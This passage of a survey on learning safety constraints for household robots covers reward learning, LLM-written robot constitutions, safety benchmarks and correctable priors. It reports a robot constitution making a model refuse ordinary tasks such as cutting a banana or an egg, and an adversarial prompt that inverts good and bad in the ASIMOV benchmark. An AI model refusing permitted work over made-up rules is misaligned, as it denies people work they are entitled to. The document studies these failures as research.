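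Masked IRL uses common sense to work out what one person's instruction refers to, which is different from supplying a constraint that everybody wants and can even conflict with it. For "Stay away from the laptop", a correct mask keeps only the positions of the hand and the laptop. The person's position gets a 0, so training pushes the reward not to depend on where the person is. An engineer using this method would have to enforce distance from people separately or exempt the person's position from the mask.

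### Preferences with reasons

People can also point out what matters by giving a reason when they choose between two attempts. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who always prefers the arm to pick up a large red box rather than a small blue one. The choices alone don't show whether size or colour matters, but the reason "because the box is larger" shows that size does.

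Their method, ReCouPLe, turns sentences into lists of numbers with a fixed language encoder, a network that gives similar lists to sentences with similar meanings. A second network, which the method trains, turns each attempt τ into a list φ(τ) of the same length. If θ is the list for the task description, the reward is φ(τ) · θ. ReCouPLe uses the list for the reason, ψ, to split φ into two parts:

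φ = φ∥ + φ⊥, where φ∥ = ((φ · ψ) / (ψ · ψ)) ψ

φ∥ is the part that points in the same direction as the reason, and φ⊥ is everything else. Suppose ψ is (1, 0), θ is (1, 1), and the two attempts are (3, 2) and (1, 0). The first attempt wins by 5 to 1. The part along the reason contributes 3 against 1, and the rest contributes 2 against 0. Training makes the part along the reason explain the choice and shrinks the other difference towards zero. If the second number had been tracking colour, colour would stop influencing the comparison.

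In the main simulated test, the researchers kept the larger cube one colour in each task during training, then swapped the colours. With two training tasks, a reward learned without reasons ranked the better attempt higher 60% of the time when the task was picking up a cube and 82% when it was placing one. ReCouPLe's stricter version scored 82% and 94%. With four tasks the gains were smaller, and the stricter version did slightly worse than the baseline on one task. When the reward was computed from camera images, where colour is a stronger distraction, the score for picking up a cube with four training tasks rose from 53% to 96%.

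ReCouPLe does not need people to explain every choice. It scored 78% on picking up a cube with reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons. A reason such as "it avoids collisions" also has the same direction in every task, so what the robot learns about it in one task could apply to the next. This transfer is more useful for shared constraints, but the evidence for it is weaker. On a simulated task outside the training set, accuracy rose from 55% to 66%, where guessing would score 50%.

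A program with access to the true reward wrote all the reasons in these experiments. Real people may give an incomplete reason, or none at all. The language encoder contributes less here than the models in Masked IRL because it only recognises similar sentences, so somebody still has to notice the collision and mention it.

### Extending a preference to new objects

A robot shown how to carry a cup of coffee around a laptop may learn a reward with a feature for distance to the laptop but no term for the tablet on the next owner's table. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) keeps the reward unchanged and instead changes how the robot describes the scene.

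A language model receives the demonstrations alongside paths the person did not prefer, such as the shortest route, and summarizes the difference as an intent. For the coffee, this might be "avoid liquids near water-sensitive electronics". When the robot encounters new objects, the model classifies each one by whether it plays the same role under that intent as an object from training. The robot then scores paths as if the tablet were the laptop, since both are water-sensitive electronics, and treats a wooden bowl as a distractor because it is not.

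Which objects count as similar depends on what the person is trying to do. For someone packing art supplies, a paintbrush has more in common with modelling clay than with a toothbrush. A system that compares words may match the paintbrush with the toothbrush, and one that compares pictures may match it with a washing-up brush.

Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four simulated tasks with more than 50 objects absent from the training scenes. They compared it with methods that match objects by image, by words, or with a language model that was not given the person's intent. GIFT picked the preferred path more often on every task. Its lead over the next best method was about 20% when packing a bag and filling a drawer, where the right grouping depends on what the person wants, and 7% when carrying a mug and sweeping up a spill. The mug task is the closest to a shared constraint, so inferring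 intent may help less when most people share the preference. On a physical Franka arm, GIFT also favoured packing the clay and storing a phone as a valuable.

GIFT needs a written description of each object, and the experiments supplied correct ones. If the robot's vision labels a tablet as a chopping board, the language model will reasonably classify it as a distractor. The model may also infer an intent that is too broad or too narrow. For example, if it summarizes the coffee demonstrations as "avoid laptops", the learned reward won't protect the tablet. GIFT has no way to abstain when the intent is uncertain.

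In GIFT, the list of features stays fixed. The system in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), called FLEX, lets people change it by talking to the robot. Suppose the owner sees the arm carrying coffee over a laptop and says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model then makes up to three edits, in this order:

1. Add. If no existing feature covers the complaint, the model proposes one, here distance to the laptop, and writes the code that measures it.
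2. Generalize. The model works out the purpose behind the complaint and widens the feature from laptops to electronic devices.
3. Mask. The model goes through the list and removes features that are irrelevant to the task, such as distance to a wooden bowl.

The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations. The researchers argue that language is good for specifying which features matter and demonstrations are good for showing how much each one matters.

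The researchers tested FLEX on seven small navigation problems that required different combinations of edits, and scored the resulting behaviour from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best. FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on all seven. A method that could only add features scored as low as 0.59, and one that could only remove them from a long list scored as low as 0.43. Asking the same language model to rewrite the whole list at once produced scores from 0.64 to 0.99. All these methods could draw on the model's common sense, so the difference came from how the researchers structured the request.

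In a longer simulated test, a robot arm received five corrections in a row while the objects on the table changed. It carried coffee near electronics, a lit candle near paper, or a bowling ball near glassware. FLEX learned the right reward after one or two corrections and kept it, while the other methods learned irrelevant features.

Twelve people then typed their own corrections. They rated FLEX above the add-only method for task performance, for understanding what they meant and for avoiding side effects. But the researchers told them which preference to teach, and participants watched a simulated arm because some competing methods made it move erratically. Given the same corrections and demonstrations recorded on a physical arm, FLEX again learned the intended reward by the end of the sequence.

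The paper reports that FLEX handles widely held preferences easily but fails on personal or counterintuitive ones. This matters less for constraints that most people want, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. A bigger problem is that FLEX ignores how strongly a person feels. If the owner says "Stay even further away from the laptop", the feature is already on the list, so the correction has no effect until a new demonstration changes its weight. Like GIFT, FLEX also assumes that every object comes with a text description of its properties.

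### Rules that a model writes

Isaac Asimov's First Law says that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. When roboticists were asked in 2009 why they didn't build in Asimov's laws, they answered that the laws were in English and they had no way to program English rules. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, point out that this is no longer an obstacle, because an engineer can put such rules straight into a language model's prompt. They call a list of these rules a constitution.

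Their team at Google DeepMind had models write the rules, since people tend to write a few general ones and miss the unusual cases. The process starts from ordinary photographs of homes and offices:

1. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, suggests a change that would make the scene hazardous, such as adding a small child next to the robot. An image generator makes the change.
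2. The model invents several situations for the new picture, with good and bad instructions for each, and writes rules that would prevent the bad ones. One such rule is never to point a running chainsaw at a living being.
3. The system merges the rules into one list. It adds a rule only if the list doesn't already cover it and the rule creates no ethical conflict.
4. The model looks for a case in which following a rule would go wrong, and amends the rule to allow for it. This step can repeat many times.

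Asimov's First Law, for example, might stop a robot surgeon from operating, because surgery injures the patient. The amended version refers to minimising harm.

To test the rules, Sermanet and colleagues built the ASIMOV benchmark from the altered pictures, hospital reports of real injuries, and moral dilemmas. A model is given a situation and an instruction and must say whether the instruction breaks the constitution. The score is how often its answer agrees with people's judgement of whether the instruction is undesirable. They also ran an adversarial version, in which the prompt reverses what the model should treat as good and bad but still requires it to follow the constitution. The table gives results for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

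| Constitution | Characters | Ordinary prompt | Adversarial prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Two rules about what a good person would do, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 32 generated rules | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% |
| 32 generated rules from science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

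The paper's top result, 84.3%, is the average of the two scores in the last row. With the ordinary prompt, that constitution beats no constitution by only 4 percentage points, and the comparison is not quite fair, because a model without rules has to answer a vaguer question about whether the instruction is undesirable. Two short rules did slightly better than 128 long ones, and one generated list did worse than no list. So most of the performance with the ordinary prompt comes from common sense the model already has, and the detailed rules mainly help when something has corrupted that common sense.

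Sermanet and colleagues give two reasons to write the rules down even if the model can produce them anyway. People can read, edit and cite written rules, and different models can share the same list, including small, fast ones that know less. These are good reasons, but the best constitution is about as long as a short book, which makes it hard to review and slow to include in every request.

The written rules also caused mistakes. In a live demonstration over video, the system correctly allowed somebody to cut a banana and refused an instruction to use the knife on a hand. Another time, it refused to cut the banana because a rule protected fragile items. It also refused to cut an egg because it classified the egg as a living thing, which the researchers consider a moral question on which people disagree. A kitchen robot with these rules would be too cautious in ways that no engineer intended.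 Sermanet and colleagues conclude that interpreting rules requires common sense, and say that their constitutions are for research, not for uses that require safety guarantees.

A constitution of this kind checks instructions. It can block "hand the knife to the child", but once it allows "put the knife in the drawer", the path of the blade depends on the robot's other software.

### Judging danger from what the robot sees

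Sermanet and colleagues noticed that a model could often answer many of the picture questions in their first ASIMOV benchmark from the text alone. They added a small set of questions whose answers depend on the picture, such as whether to place a finger under a particular object. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) extended this work in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* with ASIMOV-2.0, which has 319 written scenarios, 287 short generated videos and 164 images with rules about what a robot can handle.

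GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury in the written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. On video, accuracy was lower by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5, while Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped less. One likely reason is that the author of a written scenario has already picked out what matters. For example, one scenario mentions that a three-year-old has a pill in his mouth, whereas a model watching a video would have to spot the pill itself.

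The models were also better at identifying dangers than at working out how to respond to them. The best models correctly predicted how an action would change the risk in 74% of written scenarios. When asked to find the last moment in a video at which a robot could still have prevented the injury, Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second of people's answers in 56% of cases. Smaller models generally did worse, which is a problem because large models may respond too slowly for robots.

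In the image test, models had to obey rules about a particular robot. For example, a model had to point to objects that a robot with a 20-kilogram lifting limit could safely pick up. The models pointed to a forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Many of the strongest models' mistakes were about what a given gripper can hold. This is an obvious gap in the argument from written experience, because people have written much more about human hands than about clamps.

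Jindal and colleagues improved a robotics model by training it on 200 labelled images to list every object, mark whether each one met the rule, and only then answer. They then trained it further, penalising it for pointing to a forbidden object. After this, the model broke the rules less often than any of the general-purpose models, and its reasoning was about half as long as before.

These scores date from September 2025, and later models do better. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that Google DeepMind's July 2026 model outperformed its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. It can stop a humanoid robot when somebody approaches and have it resume once the area is clear.

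Google DeepMind released a new version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, on the same day. It now tests whether a model can supervise a robot safely, rather than whether it can answer questions about danger. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, a model has to refuse tasks that break the robot's limits, trigger a protective stop when hardware fails or a person comes too close, withhold tasks that the robot probably can't do, and ask for help when an instruction or scene is unclear. The announcement, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), gives no scores for ASIMOV-Agentic. GIFT can't ask for help, an ability that would let a robot check with its owner before treating a tablet as a chopping board.

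Models can also score a robot's progress on a task, and general-purpose reward models do this across many tasks. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 placed video frames in the correct fifth of a task 57.4% of the time, against 20% for guessing. It outperformed competing models, but a reward based on its estimates would often be wrong about whether the last movement helped.

Language models also inherit the faults of their training text. Amin and colleagues warn that the models can invent things and amplify biases, and a biased rule about people would apply in every task. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, none of them a perfect barrier, with separate layers for common-sense, physical and operational safety. In the kitchen, a sensor and a written formula could handle the stopping distance, while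 the language model covers what the formula leaves out, such as the laptop under the cup.

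## The case for keeping the prior uncertain and open to correction

Priors from every source contain mistakes. Engineers forget to account for the laptop, constraints learned from demonstrations can keep a robot out of harmless parts of the kitchen, and a language model may stop a robot from cutting an egg. People who hold the fifth view expect such mistakes to continue, so they care most about what a robot does with a prior that might be wrong. They want the robot to treat each constraint as evidence about what people want, act cautiously where it lacks such evidence, and change the constraint when somebody corrects it.

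Unlike a fixed prior, an uncertain one that people can correct only has to be roughly right when the robot leaves the factory, as long as the robot does nothing irreversible before they correct it. Keeping the prior uncertain is also compatible with the other four views, since a robot can be uncertain about a rule whether the rule came from an engineer, a set of recordings or a language model.

### Reading a written reward as evidence

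Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, argue that a robot should trust a reward as a guide to good behaviour only in the settings the engineer had in mind when writing it. In their example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target across dirt and grass. She rewards reaching the target and makes dirt preferable to grass. The robot then comes across lava, which Alice's reward has no term for. A robot that takes the reward literally gives lava a weight of zero and drives through it.

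Inverse reward design infers what Alice wanted from what she wrote and where she expected the robot to work. It assumes that she is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the setting she has in mind:

P(w̃ | w, M) = exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

Here w̃ is the set of weights Alice wrote, w is the set she wants, and M is the setting she considered. φ̃ is the average total of each feature, such as the number of dirt cells crossed, when a robot follows w̃ in M. A larger β means a more skilful designer, and Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward she could have written.

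Bayes' rule combines this likelihood with a prior over w. Since M contains no lava, the lava total in φ̃ is zero whatever reward Alice writes, so the lava weight drops out of the likelihood. The robot remains as uncertain about lava as it was before it read her reward. It does learn about dirt and grass, because different weights on those lead to different paths in M.

Calculating Z(w) exactly would require planning a path for every reward Alice could have written. One approximation replaces the written reward with β imaginary demonstrations of the behaviour it produces in M, then runs ordinary IRL on them. The more the robot trusts Alice, the larger β is.

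### Planning for the worst case

Uncertainty alone may not keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose each dirt cell subtracts 1 point from the reward, and the lava weight is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10. The short route crosses four dirt cells and one lava cell, and the detour crosses nine dirt cells.

| How the robot scores a route | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's reward, taken literally | −4 | −9 |
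| Average over the possible rewards | −4 | −9 |
| Worst of the possible rewards | −14 | −9 |

A robot that maximises the average reward still crosses the lava, because the good and bad possibilities cancel. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot sample a set of rewards from the posterior and choose the path ξ that does best under the worst of them:

maximise over ξ: min over w of w · φ(ξ)

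The worst case depends on where the zero of the reward scale lies, which is usually arbitrary. The researchers tried several reference points and got the best results by comparing each path with typical behaviour in Alice's original setting. They also found it more reliable to take the worst reward separately at each step, because a small sample may include one reward function that penalises lava and another that penalises grass, but none that penalises both.

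The experiments used simulated maps, with a program in the role of Alice. Her map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. When the robot had a feature for lava, it reliably avoided it. In a harder version, the robot had no feature for lava, only 50 noisy measurements of each cell. It still avoided lava when Alice's reward was a formula over the raw measurements. It did much worse when a classifier first had to label each cell as dirt, grass or target. The behaviour it learned from then depended on those labels, so it was harder to match with a weighted sum of the raw measurements.

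Another test gave the robot two sensors whose readings always agreed on Alice's map. On the new map, some cells registered as a target on one sensor and as grass on the other. Alice's reward could have relied on either sensor, so the cautious robot went to a cell that registered as a target on both.

Worst-case planning also makes the robot avoid good things it has not seen before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, which the robot would avoid as carefully as lava. A kitchen robot that planned this way might refuse to reach past a new fruit bowl. They expect that robots will have to ask the designer about such cases, so worst-case planning is most useful while the robot waits for an answer.

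### Writing one reward for each kitchen

A designer can give the robot more evidence by writing several rewards. An engineer who wants one reward for every kitchen usually adjusts the weights until the arm behaves well in one, finds that it now misbehaves in another, and starts again. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the engineer write a separate reward for each setting and then combine them:

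P(θ | all the written rewards) ∝ P(θ) × P(θ̃₁ | θ, M₁) × P(θ̃₂ | θ, M₂) × …

Each θ̃ is the reward written for one setting M, and each likelihood has the same form as in inverse reward design. Suppose the first kitchen has a person but no vase, and the second has a vase but no person. The engineer can leave the vase weight at any value in the first kitchen. The likelihood for the first kitchen is the same for every vase weight, so it doesn't affect what the robot learns about vases in the second.

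In the main test, 60 people recruited online set weights for a simulated seven-joint arm near a table, a vase and a person. The four features were the arm's distances to the person's head, the person's torso, the vase and the table. Participants saw the path they were supposed to produce and moved sliders until the arm followed it. Another 30 people did a similar task on grid maps. Across the two studies, writing a separate reward for each setting took 51.4% less time on average than writing one for all of them. In new settings, the shortfall in reward from the best possible path was also 69.8% smaller with the combined reward. The combined reward still did better when the researchers treated the single reward as evidence too, so dividing the work itself helped.

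In further tests on grid maps, dividing the work helped most when each map contained three or four of the five kinds of terrain. The advantage mostly disappeared when every map contained all five, since the designer then had to balance them all at once. It also disappeared when each map had only two, because both methods were then easy. With three, seven or nine maps instead of five, the combined reward was still better, but the time saved was no longer significant.

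These studies gave people the right answer in advance, which a real designer would not have. The robot also planned with the average of the posterior, so it had a better estimate of the reward but was no more cautious. If none of the kitchens contained a laptop, the prior would still determine the laptop's weight in the combined reward.

### Driving around mud that nobody demonstrated

When the data do not determine a reward weight, the robot's behaviour depends on the prior. Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, compared two priors in this situation. A person drove a simulated ground vehicle through part of a village that had grass but no mud, staying almost entirely on asphalt. The vehicle then had to cross other parts of the village that had mud.

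The researchers considered 64 possible rewards, with a weight of −2, −1, 0 or 1 for each of the three terrains. One prior was uniform, except that it ruled out rewards with the same weight for every terrain. The other was a Dirichlet distribution, which let them favor some terrains over others. After training, the method measured how uncertain each weight still was, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the uncertainty was at least 0.99, the vehicle used the lowest possible weight, and otherwise it used the average. The researchers compared the method with ordinary IRL and averaged each result over five runs.

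| | Uniform prior | Informed prior | Ordinary IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of route in mud, test 1 | 20.9% | 6.2% | 31.2% |
| Share of route in mud, test 2 | 0% | 0% | 17.2% |
| Share of route in mud, test 3 | 0% | 0% | 89.9% |
| Path length, test 1 | 335.8 | 343.4 | 327.0 |
| Path length, test 2 | 436.0 | 431.0 | 267.2 |
| Path length, test 3 | 454.6 | 492.6 | 465.0 |

An informed prior was not always necessary, since the vehicle avoided mud completely with either prior in two of the three tests, but it cut the time in mud by more than two-thirds in the first test. Caution added little to the path length in the first and third tests but made the path more than 60% longer in the second. Ordinary IRL left mud at its starting weight of 0, above grass at −0.304, so the vehicle preferred mud, for which it had no data, to grass, which the driver had avoided.

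The special rule for very uncertain weights seems not to have affected this result. The uncertainty about mud was below the threshold with both the uniform prior (0.981) and the informed one (0.797), so the vehicle used the average weights, which were −0.687 and −1.253 respectively. An unseen terrain was likely to look worse than asphalt from the start, because the four candidate weights average −0.5 and the demonstrations pushed asphalt to the top value of 1. With a stricter threshold of 0.95, the uniform prior would have given both grass and mud a weight of −2, and the vehicle could not have distinguished a terrain the driver disliked from one nobody had tried.

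### Can a prior be neutral?

Ellis and colleagues' uniform prior influenced behaviour through its list of candidate weights. A uniform prior can also favour some policies even when its range is symmetrical. Suppose an arm can carry the cup past a person by one route on the left or either of two routes on the right. If the robot draws each route's reward independently from the same uniform distribution, the route with the highest reward has a two-thirds chance of being on the right. The prior therefore favours passing on the right before any demonstration.

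Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, prove that the uniform prior Ramachandran and Amir suggested can have this kind of bias, because the set of rewards that makes one policy optimal can have a larger volume than the set for another. Their replacement is also uniform, but it limits the long-term value that a reward can produce and how much worse one action can be than another, instead of limiting the reward itself. With the right limits, the sets of rewards for all policies that the demonstrator might follow have the same volume.

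These priors also make the average reward easy to calculate. For a demonstrator who always acts optimally, it is 1 for each demonstrated action and 0 for every other action in the same state. In states the demonstrator never visited, all actions get the same reward. For one model of a noisily rational demonstrator, the average reward is the logarithm of the probability of each action. In tests on a 10 × 10 grid, the researchers reversed the direction controls after the demonstration, and the resulting policies tried to repeat the demonstrator's actions as far as possible.

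Lazzati and Metelli designed their priors for cases where nobody has any other information, and they show that the lack of bias may not carry over to a new environment. But the designers of a kitchen robot already know that it should not hit people, so a useful shared constraint has to be biased. If somebody sat in a new place, the arm would enter states that nobody had demonstrated, and this average reward would treat a movement towards the person like any other. An unbiased prior still has the advantage that engineers must state any preference openly, instead of introducing one by accident through the choice of range.

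### How many corrections it takes

How quickly people can correct a constraint depends on how strongly the robot believes it at the start. Suppose the robot has a wrong constraint, such as "never reach behind the kettle", and gives it a probability of 0.999. Somebody pushes the arm behind the kettle, a correction that is three times as likely if the constraint is false as if it is true. Bayes' rule then divides the odds in favour of the constraint by three:

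odds after n corrections = 999 / 3ⁿ

After six corrections, the odds are 999/729, a probability of 0.58. After seven, they are 999/2,187, a probability of 0.31. The table shows how many corrections it takes to bring other starting values below one half.

| Starting probability | Corrections needed |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 5 |
| 0.999 | 7 |
| 0.999999 | 13 |
| 1 | No number is enough |

Even if a robot initially assigns a one-in-a-million probability to the alternative to its rule, 13 corrections are enough to make that alternative the more probable of the two. If the rule's prior probability is exactly 1, the alternative has a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. An engineer who wants a very firm rule that people can still correct should therefore set the prior close to 1 but not at 1.

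A probability below one half may not be low enough for the robot to stop obeying the constraint. Suppose the robot would lose 100 points by breaking a true constraint and 2 by taking the long way round. The long way is worth taking until the probability falls below 2%, which takes ten corrections if it starts at 0.999. If breaking the constraint would lose only 4 points, the robot should change course once the probability falls below one half, which takes seven corrections. A robot that weighs losses this way gives up constraints that are dangerous to break more slowly than trivial ones, even if it believed them equally at the start.

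The calculation assumes that each correction is independent evidence and that the robot correctly identifies what the correction is about. Seven pushes from one person annoyed about the same kettle are not independent, so they should count for less than seven from different people on different days.

### When no reward explains the push

A robot can be uncertain about all its weights and still misinterpret a correction if it lacks the right feature. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a person who pushes a robot's arm away from their body. The robot has a feature for distance to the table but none for distance to people. The push happens to bring the arm closer to the table, so an ordinary learning method infers that the person wants the arm to stay low.

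Their method is an earlier version of the check that later prompted a robot to ask for a new feature. It compares the actual push u with u*, the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of joint forces, seven for this arm. If the squared effort was 10 and the smallest possible was 9, β̂ is 3.5, and the person was probably trying to change a known feature. If the smallest possible was 2, β̂ is about 0.44, because most of the effort went into something the robot has no feature for. The method uses β̂ to estimate the probability that the push was relevant. It changes the weights less when that probability is low, and not at all when it is zero.

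The researchers calibrated the method by recording 12 people pushing a physical arm as it carried a cup. Relevant pushes had significantly higher values of β̂. In a second study, 12 participants corrected the arm when it carried the cup too high or at the wrong angle. The method performed about as well as ordinary learning when the robot had the necessary feature. When the feature was missing, the arm's behaviour was significantly closer to what people wanted than with ordinary learning, and participants reported less unintended learning.

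*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to full demonstrations. The robot keeps a joint probability distribution over the weights and how well they explain the person's behaviour. In one test, it had features for efficiency, the table and a laptop, but none for the person's body. After a perfect demonstration of keeping a cup away from the body, it gave almost equal probability to all the weights, at the lowest level of confidence. When a real person imperfectly demonstrated keeping the cup near the table, the robot still learned the right weights, with moderately high confidence.

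The researchers suggest that when confidence is low, the robot can either stop and ask or ignore the correction and carry on. Ignoring it prevents the robot from learning something false about the table, but leaves the arm too close to the person who pushed it away. For a correction that might be about safety, stopping to ask seems much better.

The check can also fail. If a combination of known features explains a push fairly well, the robot may mistake a missing feature for slight clumsiness in the person pushing. Bobu and colleagues expect this to happen more often as robots become able to represent more rewards, and say that only much more varied human input can reveal the problem. A neural network that can fit almost any single push may therefore be harder to check than a short list of features.

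### Changing a safety limit in words

Recent systems let people change safety limits by describing what they want. *From Words to Safety* (2025) argues that engineers cannot anticipate every situational or personal limit, but that people without technical training can often state one in a sentence. Its framework for mobile robots uses a vision-language model to relate the sentence to what the robot sees, then passes the limit to the system that controls the robot's movement. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes a related method by Santos and colleagues (2025). When a person's words change a safety limit, the method starts from the previous controller instead of computing a new one, and it keeps the controller within specified bounds.

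*A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) stores constraints separately from the planner so the robot can reuse them across tasks and scenes. An inspector model checks each plan and sends the planner any constraints the plan missed. A reviewer then validates the inspector's feedback before the system learns from it or adds a new constraint to the store. A similar review could also apply to feedback from people.

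Enforcing a safety limit may be easier than working out what it should be. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) discusses CORE, a system that infers safety rules from camera images and keeps a robot inside the resulting boundaries. In 30 trials with a four-legged robot, CORE's remaining failures came from misreading the situation or misplacing a boundary, and none from failing to enforce a correct one. A person's correction therefore needs to change how the robot interprets the scene, because a stricter controller would only enforce the wrong boundary more reliably.

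### Can people talk a robot out of a good limit?

One objection is that people's corrections can also remove a correct constraint. The same seven corrections that remove a mistaken rule about the kettle would remove a correct rule about people. Somebody in a hurry might keep telling the arm to take the straight path, and a child might do it as a game. A correction about something else could also remove the rule. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, a language model selects which features are still relevant after each complaint. If it classified distance to people as irrelevant to a complaint about coffee, it could delete that feature after a single sentence.

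Tsai and colleagues propose that such commands should not be able to override some protections. If somebody tells the robot to move at an unsafe speed, it should limit the speed or refuse, because a command can be unsafe even when the person has the authority to give it. Other parts of the robot may fail, but they must not be able to bypass the safety mechanism. They say their proposal depends on this condition, and they have not built a system that meets it.

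They also want a restriction to stay in force until the robot has fresh evidence that the restriction can be lifted. Suppose a robot wipes up paint with a dark cloth, and somebody interrupts it while it is rinsing the cloth. If it later has to wipe a pale chair, it should check the cloth or use another one, even if the cloth is recorded as "cleaned". Likewise, while its sensors are blocked, the robot should not suspend its rule about people because someone says nobody is in the kitchen.

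Engineers could combine these ideas by fixing the distance the arm needs to stop and leaving any extra distance adjustable. Using the earlier figures, the kitchen arm needs 0.91 metres. If it normally keeps 1.5 metres away, its owner could ask it to come closer, but not closer than 0.91 metres. Requests for more distance carry less risk, so the robot could accept them from anyone, although too many would leave it unable to do its job.

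It is hard to decide which limits to fix, because a fixed limit works like a belief held with probability 1, which the household's corrections cannot change. Even the 0.91-metre stopping distance would cause trouble if it always applied, since the arm could not hand anyone a cup from that far away. The household could not add an exception for handovers by correcting the robot, but the manufacturer could, after reviewing reports from many homes and testing the change.

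## Do learned penalties and limits carry over to new tasks and robots?

A manufacturer would like to teach a rule such as "keep away from people" once and install it in every robot, for every job. The rule could fail if a new task offers more reward for breaking it, or if a new robot needs more room to stop. Researchers have studied both problems, mostly with proofs and small simulations.

### Folding the limit into the reward

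Multi-task ICL and similar methods nest three searches. They look for a constraint c, for the multiplier λ that enforces it, and for the best policy under both. For a single task, the problem is

max over c, max over λ > 0, min over π: J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc)

where r is the known task reward, π_E is the expert, and J(π, f) is the total of f that policy π collects.

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), pointed out that c and λ appear only as a product. Doubling one and halving the other changes nothing, so a method can drop λ and learn the product directly. This is ordinary IRL, except that the robot already has the task reward and learns only a penalty to subtract from it. Dropping λ works if the method can represent every positive multiple of any cost function it can represent. A network whose output must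 lie between 0 and 1 can't do this, so their preferred version puts no upper bound on the output.

Hugessen and colleagues tested the shortcut on five simulated robots, including an ant and a two-legged runner, which mostly had to stay out of part of the space they could move in. The basic version broke the rules less often than an established ICL method that keeps λ. A version with several refinements also earned more reward before its first violation. Results varied widely between runs, and the two methods trained their policies with different algorithms, so the researchers do not conclude that the shortcut is always better. They measured performance only on the tasks the robots had learned from.

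### The same penalty on a more rewarding task

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reply that a penalty learned this way may not protect anyone on a new task. In their example, a robot can take a path through an unsafe state or a safe path around it. The unsafe path earns 2 and the safe path earns 1, but the expert takes the safe one. The robot explains this with a penalty of 1 + β on the unsafe state, where β is some positive number. On the new task, the unsafe path earns 2 + β and the safe path 1 − β. With β = 0.5, the penalty is 1.5:

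| | Unsafe path | Safe path |
|---|---|---|
| Training task, task reward only | 2 | 1 |
| Training task, with the penalty | 0.5 | 1 |
| New task, task reward only | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| New task, with the penalty | 1 | 0.5 |

With a learned penalty of 1.5 for visiting the unsafe state, the robot takes the safe path in training but the unsafe one on the new task. Before the penalty, the unsafe path earns 1 more reward than the safe path in training and 2 more on the new task. Any penalty above 1 explains what the expert did, so the demonstrations give no reason to prefer 100 to 1.5, although a penalty of 100 would have kept the robot safe in both tasks. A limit of zero visits to the unsafe state would also rule out the unsafe path in both.

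A second example shows the same effect in a small grid, where a robot can reach a goal worth 10 points by a shortcut through a forbidden cell or by a detour that is two steps longer. The discount factor γ is 0.7, so each step of delay cuts the value of the goal by 30%. The shortcut is worth 10 × 0.7² = 4.9 and the detour 10 × 0.7⁴ = 2.4. A penalty of 3 lowers the shortcut to 1.9, so the robot takes the detour. Yue and colleagues then double the value of the goal and make some moves random. The shortcut is now worth 6.8 after the penalty and the detour about 4.0, so the robot goes through the forbidden cell.

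One study compared learned penalties with learned limits on four maps of 7 × 7 cells. The goal was worth 1 point in training and 2, 7, 7 and 15 points on the new versions of the maps, where the chance of a random move also rose from 5% to 10%. In training, the robot reached safe behaviour in fewer rounds with the penalty. On the new versions, the penalty led it into forbidden cells, whereas with the limit, violations fell to about zero and the robot earned as much reward as the expert. The same pattern appeared with a simulated two-legged runner, even though its reward rose by only 10% and the sensor readings became slightly noisy.

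In all these tests, the robot still had the same goal in the same place. The tests show that a learned limit can still work when the size of the task's reward changes. Evidence that the limit carries over to new tasks would be stronger if, for example, a limit learned from carrying cups also worked for clearing plates.

The disagreement is also narrower than it seems, because Yue and colleagues tested only a penalty that kept its old size. Hugessen and colleagues say that a robot can use the function learned by their shortcut as a constraint on the new task, with a new multiplier. In the two-path example, the robot would treat the penalty of 1.5 as a cost, set the limit at zero, and avoid the unsafe state however much reward the path offered. Yue and colleagues' result is therefore a good reason not to reuse a penalty unchanged, but it does not rule out the shortcut as a way of learning.

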